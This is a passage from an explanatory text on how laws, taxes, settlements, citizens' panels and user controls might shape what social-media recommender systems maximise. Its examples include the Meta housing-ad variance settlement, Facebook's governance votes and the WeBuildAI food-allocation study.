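American courts can enforce a duty to reduce harm by awarding damages. At the Los Angeles trial where jurors saw Meta's emails about time spent, a young woman said Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 would have blocked claims about what other users posted. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta to pay 70% of the total.

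A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about sexual exploitation of children and what Meta had told the public about safety, so it is less directly relevant to ranking.

Neither sum matters much to companies of this size, but the Los Angeles trial was a test case for many similar suits, and a thousand awards of $6 million would total $6 billion. A company that expected to lose that often would have reason to treat compulsive use by teenagers as an expense, even if no official chose its weights.

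Damages are an imprecise way to change a feed's objective, though. The jury didn't say how much autoplay is too much, or whether a feed ranked by likes would have been acceptable. A company could respond by improving its feed, or it could add warnings and age checks, settle claims, and leave the feed unchanged. Jurors also judge one person's history, and an app's effect on a child is hard to separate from everything else in that child's life.

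### Taxing digital advertising

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, to make the advertising business less profitable. They argue that ad-funded platforms profit from holding people's attention, often by provoking strong emotions, and that the tax would encourage other business models and help smaller rivals compete.

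The tax would work differently from how people might expect. Suppose a large platform can choose among three ways of running its service, all of which cost the same to run:

| Business model | Income per user | After a 50% ad tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ads, with a feed ranked for maximum viewing | $50 | $25 |
| Ads, with a gentler feed | $40 | $20 |
| Subscriptions, no ads | $30 | $30 |

The platform earns most from showing ads and maximising viewing before the tax, and from subscriptions after it. But if people won't subscribe, the aggressive feed still earns more than the gentle one, because the tax halves the earnings from both. An advertising tax can therefore push a company out of advertising, but it gives a company that keeps selling ads little reason to change its ranking.

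A tax on advertising revenue could, however, make other penalties more effective. If showing a scam ad brings in $0.10 and the expected fine is $0.06, a company that seeks only profit will show it. With a 50% tax, the company keeps $0.05, which is less than the expected fine, so showing the ad loses money. The tax can also hurt users by discouraging moderation. Moderation that costs $0.06 and protects $0.10 of advertising revenue is profitable without the tax but not with it.

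The proposed tax would take half the revenue from each extra ad, which is more than Meta's usual profit margin (its operating profit in 2024 was about 42% of its revenue). Meta would have to raise prices, cut costs or find other income. Advertisers would probably pay part of the tax. When Austria introduced a 5% tax on digital advertising, Google added a 5% surcharge to ads shown there.

If platforms switched to subscriptions, people who couldn't afford them would lose services that are now free. Subscriptions wouldn't guarantee a different objective either, since Netflix also treats time spent as its best proxy for satisfaction.

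Maryland has the best-known American version. Since 2022 it has taxed digital advertising in the state at 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Those rates are far below Acemoglu and Johnson's, and the tax is designed to raise money, so we can't learn from it whether their tax would change a feed. Companies have fought Maryland's tax in court from the start. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a provision that barred them from listing the tax separately on customers' bills, because it restricted what they could say about the tax.

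A government can also use an advertising tax against its political opponents. Louisiana, under the influence of Huey Long, did this in the 1930s by taxing the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week, most of which opposed him. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1936. A threshold of $500 million would similarly single out a few large companies, and a government could offer to exempt those that treated it well.

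### A numerical limit for housing ads

The clearest American example of a public authority changing what a system maximises is a case about housing ads. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw these ads. Meta settled within days.

Facebook had already agreed in 2019 to stop housing advertisers from choosing audiences by age, sex or postcode. But audits showed that ad delivery could stay skewed even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral, because other data can stand in for a forbidden characteristic. The new settlement therefore covered delivery as well as targeting. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and had to build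 a "Variance Reduction System" to correct skewed delivery.

The system compares the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting, with the people who actually see the ad. The gap between them is:

variance = ½ × Σ |share of actual audience − share of eligible audience|

Suppose an eligible audience is 60% white, 25% Black and 15% Hispanic, but the ad's viewers are 72% white, 18% Black and 10% Hispanic. The differences are 12, 7 and 5 points, and the variance is half their sum, 12%. This means 12 of every 100 views would have to go to someone from a different group to match the eligible audience. Meta closes the gap by adjusting bids. If the ad is worth $0.08 for a viewer and the best rival is worth $0.10, raising the bid by 30% lifts the ad's value to $0.104, so the ad wins the auction.

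The agreement required Meta to meet compliance targets in stages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing ads covered when measured by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it from their surnames and where they live.

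An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviewed the results. According to its report for the Justice Department, it independently calculated the variance for each housing ad and checked how sensitive the figures were to the privacy protection and the estimates of race. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) that Guidehouse had confirmed it was meeting the standards. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024. The independent tests by Imana and colleagues also found that the correction narrowed the racial gap, though it reduced reach.

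Meta's auctions still maximise total value, but for housing ads they must stay within a limit the government negotiated. This guardrail is like the one that protected Meta's revenue from its anti-fraud team, but it limits harm, and Meta bears the financial risk. The limit mattered far more than the fine, which was the legal maximum of $115,054, an amount Meta earned about every half a minute.

This was unusually practical because the law already listed the groups to protect, both sides agreed on a number, and a court could enforce it. No comparable agreement exists on how much polarization a feed may cause. The measure can also miss skewed targeting, since an ad aimed at a mostly white area could have a variance of zero. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies after that date, but the agreement's targets and outside reviews do not unless someone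 renews it.

### China's officially approved values

China tells companies which values their recommenders should serve. Rules that took effect on 1 March 2022 require recommendation services to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", phrases that in practice refer to content the Communist Party approves of. Platforms must display such content in prominent places, including home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator.

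The same rules give users rights similar to those that campaigners seek in Europe. Platforms must let people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the software uses to describe their interests. Platforms may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In late 2024 the regulator began a campaign against feeds that confine people to narrow interests, and the following year Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published explanations of its algorithm.

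Switching off personalisation gives users some control over their own feeds, but they still see the approved content that the state promotes to everyone on the home page and in the popular searches.

Critics of democratic control fear rules like these, under which a government decides what people see and calls it the public good. The rules show that such control is technically easy. A state that can order a platform to favour reliable information or demote harmful posts can use the same power to favour itself, and a vague phrase such as "positive energy" lets officials decide later what it means.

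The authorities had that power before the 2022 rules. In 2018 they shut down a popular joke-sharing app run by ByteDance, and the company's founder publicly apologised for a product out of step with "socialist core values". The political scientists Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan collected trending videos on Douyin in 2020 and found that accounts linked to the government had produced a large share of them. Most of these videos weren't about politics and used the same attention-grabbing style as other videos. We can't tell from this whether Douyin favoured them or officials had learned to make what its algorithm would promote.

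China's experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen where courts can overrule the government and voters can remove it, but it is better evidence about which powers are dangerous. An order to promote approved opinions helps whoever is in office, while a rule against using viewing time, or a 10% limit on skewed housing ads, is hard to use for propaganda. The European duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" falls between these, because a regulator has to decide what damages public debate. The Commission's detailed demands to TikTok have so far been about repetition and compulsive use, issues on which the Commission has less to gain politically.

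## Steering by votes, citizens' panels and users' own choice

Laws leave the decisions to legislators, regulators and judges. Some companies and researchers have tried more direct ways of giving people influence, from referendums to settings that let each user adjust their own feed.

### Facebook's referendums

Facebook let its users vote on its rules three times. The first vote, in April 2009, followed protests over who controlled the information people posted. Users chose between Facebook's old terms and a new version, and the result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users voted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), 0.32% did. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Facebook executive Elliot Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) give the figures for the two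 later votes.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Voted to keep the old documents | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | 0.32% | about 25% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% | 300 million |

Facebook adopted its own proposals after every vote. It waived the turnout threshold in 2009, when most voters supported its proposal, but treated the results as advisory in 2012, when nearly nine in ten voters opposed its proposals.

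The most disputed changes in the last vote would end the referendums and let Facebook share data with services such as Instagram, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook site governance vote closes, announcement on changes to follow*. Facebook's rules called for a vote whenever a proposal drew more than 7,000 comments. AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reported the company's complaint that this rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Earlier that year, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage had pointed out that regulators in the United States and Ireland now checked Facebook's privacy practices, which they hadn't done when the votes began.

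The low turnout doesn't prove that people were indifferent. The Los Angeles Times estimated that working out how the two sets of terms differed took an hour. In December 2012, a binding result would also have required almost as many voters as the United States had people, so users had little reason to think their vote would count. Before the 2009 vote, researchers had called it "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

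None of the votes was about ranking. A simpler question, such as whether feeds should show more posts from friends, might have drawn more voters. But ten times the turnout of December 2012 would still have been under 1% of users. People who object to a change are also more likely to vote than people who don't mind it.

### Panels chosen by lot

A company can get a more representative answer from far fewer people if it draws them at random and pays them for their time. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, proposed "platform assemblies" of this kind in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*. In the paper's example, Mark Zuckerberg pays an independent organisation to hold an assembly on political ads. About 100 people drawn by lot spend one to three weekends hearing from experts and interest groups, and at least one more debating and voting. Facebook commits in advance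 either to adopt any proposal with more than 70% support or at least to explain in detail why it rejects any with more than 50%.

A panel of 100 is large enough to reflect a clear majority. If 60% of users favour a change, a random panel will include at least 50 supporters about 98% of the time, but the chance that it will include more than 70 is below 2%. The 70% rule would therefore rarely bind Facebook on such a question unless the discussion changed people's minds.

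In *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya lists what recommenders should reward among the questions that platforms have to answer. In a talk with the same title, Ovadya (2022) said one motive was to let people decide for themselves whether rankings should help bridge divides. The paper argues that companies might agree to this because their chief executives often don't want the blame for decisions in which every option looks bad. But the company would still choose the question, and only its own promise would commit it to following the answer.

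Meta has since held five panels, which it calls Community Forums. Participants study prepared material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer a survey. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta promised to publish the results of its forum on virtual reality and explain any action it took, but it did not promise to follow the results. Two British public bodies have also consulted panels about recommendations or ads, as reported in Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) and Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Citizens' Juries on New Routes to Viable Online Advertising* (2025). The table draws on these two reports, Meta's list of its forums and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*.

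| Organiser and year | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | 257 people in 5 countries | Misleading posts about climate change |
| Meta, 2022 | Over 6,300 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in 4 countries | Principles for generative AI |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in 5 countries | How AI agents should personalise what they do |
| Meta and other companies, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Uses of AI agents |
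| UK government's adviser on data ethics, 2019 | 147 people in Great Britain | Recommendations and targeted ads |
| UK privacy regulator, 2025 | 32 people in Great Britain | Use of data in online ads |

All seven panels were advisory, and none decided what a feed or an ad system should maximise. The climate panels came closest. According to BIT, the consultancy that ran them with Meta, participants spent three days considering posts that mislead without making a claim that fact-checkers could disprove. They could recommend that Meta add information, limit the spread of the posts, ban the posts or do nothing. In all five countries, people most favoured adding information. They generally opposed moving the posts down the feed, because they thought this would stifle discussion.

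This result is hard to interpret, because the organisers didn't tell participants how well each option was likely to work. Participants might have voted differently if they had known how many fewer users would see a misleading post under each option. It is also unclear what the panels changed. Meta responded with a list of measures, but some, such as its climate information pages, already existed. Meta does credit the virtual reality forum with one new feature, mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces.

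Kasy (2026) suggests giving real power to randomly chosen, representative panels of the people affected, which would meet regularly, gather information and then make decisions. Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, proposes several layers of councils that could write rules for platforms and judge disputes.

Kasy's other suggestion is liquid democracy, in which everyone can vote on a question or hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. This would help turnout, since people who don't want to read the documents could still take part. In Facebook's December 2012 vote, each voter would have had to cast about 450 votes, counting their own, to reach 30% turnout. But people who are already famous might collect many of the votes. If 100,000 fans gave their votes to a popular video maker, that person would cast 100,001 votes even on questions where they have a personal interest,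 such as whether the feed should favour popular video makers.

### What people say they want

The 2019 British panel met for two days and discussed content recommendations as well as ads. When the organisers asked participants to design their own online services, every group included some personalisation. Participants were then shocked to learn how much companies infer about them. In a follow-up survey of about 2,200 adults, only 7% expected companies to use information about their interactions with other people, and 23% expected companies to use inferred characteristics. Ipsos MORI found that existing controls didn't help most people shape what they saw.

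The government's adviser, CDEI, recommended more user control over personalisation, public archives of high-risk ads, and powers to make platforms share data with independent researchers. These measures would make the systems easier to inspect and adjust, but companies would still choose the objective.

Participants in the 2025 juries broadly accepted ads based on the page someone is reading, even without consent, but wanted companies to ask before tracking people from site to site. They wanted consent more strongly for ads on more sensitive subjects, such as medical conditions. Because only 32 people took part, Thinks Insight & Strategy warn against treating the findings as representative.

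Surveys also show that many people dislike what they see. *Algorithms and democracy* (Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2026), research for the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra, reports that more than a third of young Europeans regularly or repeatedly encountered problematic content. Half said that political and social discussions on social media left them disappointed, afraid, angry or sad. But someone can feel angry about a discussion and still want to see it, so an engineer can't tell from these answers which posts to move down.

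Overall, people seem to want personalisation with less surveillance and more control. That is useful guidance on data, but it doesn't settle how much weight a ranking should give engagement, variety or accuracy. To find that out, a survey would have to ask people to choose between feeds with different mixes of the three.

### Letting people build the formula

Panels and surveys produce answers in words, which engineers then have to turn into numbers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried having people produce the numbers themselves. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff decided which organisation got each donation. Sending food to nearby organisations saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas can miss out. A fifth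 of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, its volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each looked at 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and chose who should get the food. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software used each person's choices to learn how much every factor mattered to them:

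score = Σ (this person's weight for a factor × the recipient's value on it)

This is much like a feed's ranking score, except that the weights reflect someone's judgement of who should get the food. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished every stage, ten preferred the model learned from their choices and five preferred their rules. One staff member favoured poorer areas when writing rules but put more weight on travel time when choosing between cases, and decided that the model learned from those choices was closer to what mattered in practice.

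For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. If there are m recipients, the one ranked kth by a model gets m − k points, and the recipient with the most points in total comes first. Nearly all participants thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

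Suppose there are three pantries. Staff and donors rank a nearby one first and one in a poor area second, while volunteers rank the one in the poor area first and the nearby one second. Recipient organisations rank the one in the poor area first and the nearby one last. With 100 votes in total, the pantry in the poor area beats the nearby one by 143 points to 133, although staff and donors, who hold 57% of the votes, preferred the nearby one.

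Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what staff had done.

| Measure | Staff | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
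| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The researchers' algorithm would have sent the food to more organisations and to poorer areas than staff did, without longer trips. But the test can't show that participation was the reason. Staff had tended to choose organisations they remembered from recent donations, so any systematic method might have done better. The researchers compared their algorithm with staff and with random choice, but not with a formula written by experts alone.

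The algorithm also wasn't binding, because it gave staff twelve suggestions and left the decision to them. The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Participants said taking part made them trust the algorithm more, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff put little weight on the factors she cared about most, such as income and access to food.

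Even a careful vote among models leaves much of the objective to whoever designs the process. Participants set the weights, but the researchers chose which factors to include, based on earlier interviews and the available data. Finocchiaro, Abebe and Shirali point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* that designers usually set the overall goal and let participants express preferences only about the items. Robertson and Salehi (2020) use the example of school places in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* to argue that satisfying individual preferences can hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to ask for better ones, just as a user who compares pairs of posts can't ask for fewer ads.

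No large feed works like this yet. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote among AI models contributed by different groups, but its researchers ran their system centrally and did not test the voting.

### Public broadcasters

A public owner can build social aims into a recommender without asking people to vote on each one. The BBC's charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, and its machine learning principles commit it to broadening its audience's horizons rather than narrowing them. ZDF, a German public broadcaster, publicly explains its recommendation algorithms and the measures it uses to judge them. In *Transparently Serving the Public* (2023), Andreas Grün and Xenija Neufeld of ZDF describe correcting the system's bias towards certain programmes and sometimes recommending things whose appeal is uncertain.

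Such a policy in effect gives some programmes a bonus. If a crime drama has a 10% chance of being someone's next choice and a documentary has a 6% chance, the documentary comes first only if its bonus is worth more than four percentage points. If the bonus is too low, the broadcaster recommends much the same programmes as a commercial service would. If it is too high, people stop following the recommendations and don't learn anything from the documentaries because they don't watch them. Broadcasters can easily measure how varied their recommendations are, but it is much harder to tell whether viewers end up better informed.

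The public influences that bonus only indirectly, through a council of members from churches, trade unions and other social groups that supervises ZDF. In 2014 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the council's seats, which gives some protection against the government using ZDF for propaganda. In Britain, AI4ME, a research partnership that includes the BBC, has asked citizens' councils about the ethics of personalised media, but those councils were advisory too.

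Broadcasters choose among programmes they have made or bought, so their experience may not apply to a network where anyone can post. IPPR, a British think tank, argues that commercial social media will always try to hold people's attention, and wants non-commercial public alternatives as well as regulation. A public network would also have to persuade people to join while their friends were still on other networks.

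### Letting each person choose

The methods above require people to agree on one objective, or at least to accept the result when they disagree. Neither is necessary if each user can choose their own ranking. Bluesky's users had built tens of thousands of feeds by 2024, and someone who dislikes one can switch to another without losing touch with anyone.

In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed something similar for the largest platforms. Each user would choose an outside company or organisation to filter and rank their posts, a service called middleware. A Facebook user might have a newspaper, a church or a university order their feed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How to Reclaim Social Media from Big Tech* (2025) says that technology executives who once tried to seem neutral now openly take sides, and gives this as a reason to look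 beyond the platforms' present owners. In Europe, the DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) calls for "algorithmic pluralism" and argues that stronger enforcement of EU law could make room for it.

Middleware has practical problems. The legal scholar Daphne Keller has asked who would pay for these services and how they could rank posts by a user's friends if those friends hadn't agreed to share them. Platforms can also refuse to cooperate. In 2024 the researcher Ethan Zuckerman asked a US court to protect a planned browser extension that would let people empty their Facebook feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. The judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman hadn't finished the tool.

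The platforms have meanwhile added their own controls. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it has linked to them and lets them ask for more or less of each in Reels, its short-video feed. YouTube began testing a home page that people can change by typing what they want to see. Elon Musk promised that X's users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, its AI model. These controls mostly affect which topics people see. Someone can ask for more cooking videos, but can't tell Instagram to stop favouring the cooking videos that people watch longest.

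Evidence on whether older controls work is mixed. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla used data from more than 20,000 volunteers and found that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick filled test accounts with videos on one topic and then pressed "Not interested". This removed 88% of that topic's recommendations from the home page but had little effect on the recommendations beside each video. The button may work better against a single obvious topic than against the mix of videos that annoys a real person.

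Many people don't know such controls exist, so they wouldn't benefit from better ones. In a survey of 300 American adults for the same study, 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button, although most of those who knew about it had used it and found it at least moderately effective.

Individual choice also does little for other people the feed affects, such as the subject of a false rumour. Suppose a gentler ranking shows people 30% fewer such rumours, and everyone initially sees the same number. If one user in ten chooses it, views of rumours across the network fall by 3%. If the platform makes it the default and one in ten switches away, they fall by 27%. The Belfer Center paper adds that the people most at risk of extremism often seek out the content that draws them in, so they are the least likely to choose a gentler feed.

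Supporters of individual choice can answer that collective decisions also harm some users. If 60% vote for a feed with less politics, the other 40% lose something they wanted, whereas separate feeds can satisfy both groups. A bad choice of feed also affects fewer people than a bad choice for the whole network, and is easier to reverse. With individual choice, no government or panel has to decide what counts as good speech, which matters most to people who expect to be in the minority.

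The two approaches can be combined by having a panel choose the default feed and letting users switch to another. The panel would then have the most influence over people who never change their settings, and the least over those who want hostile or misleading posts enough to seek them out.
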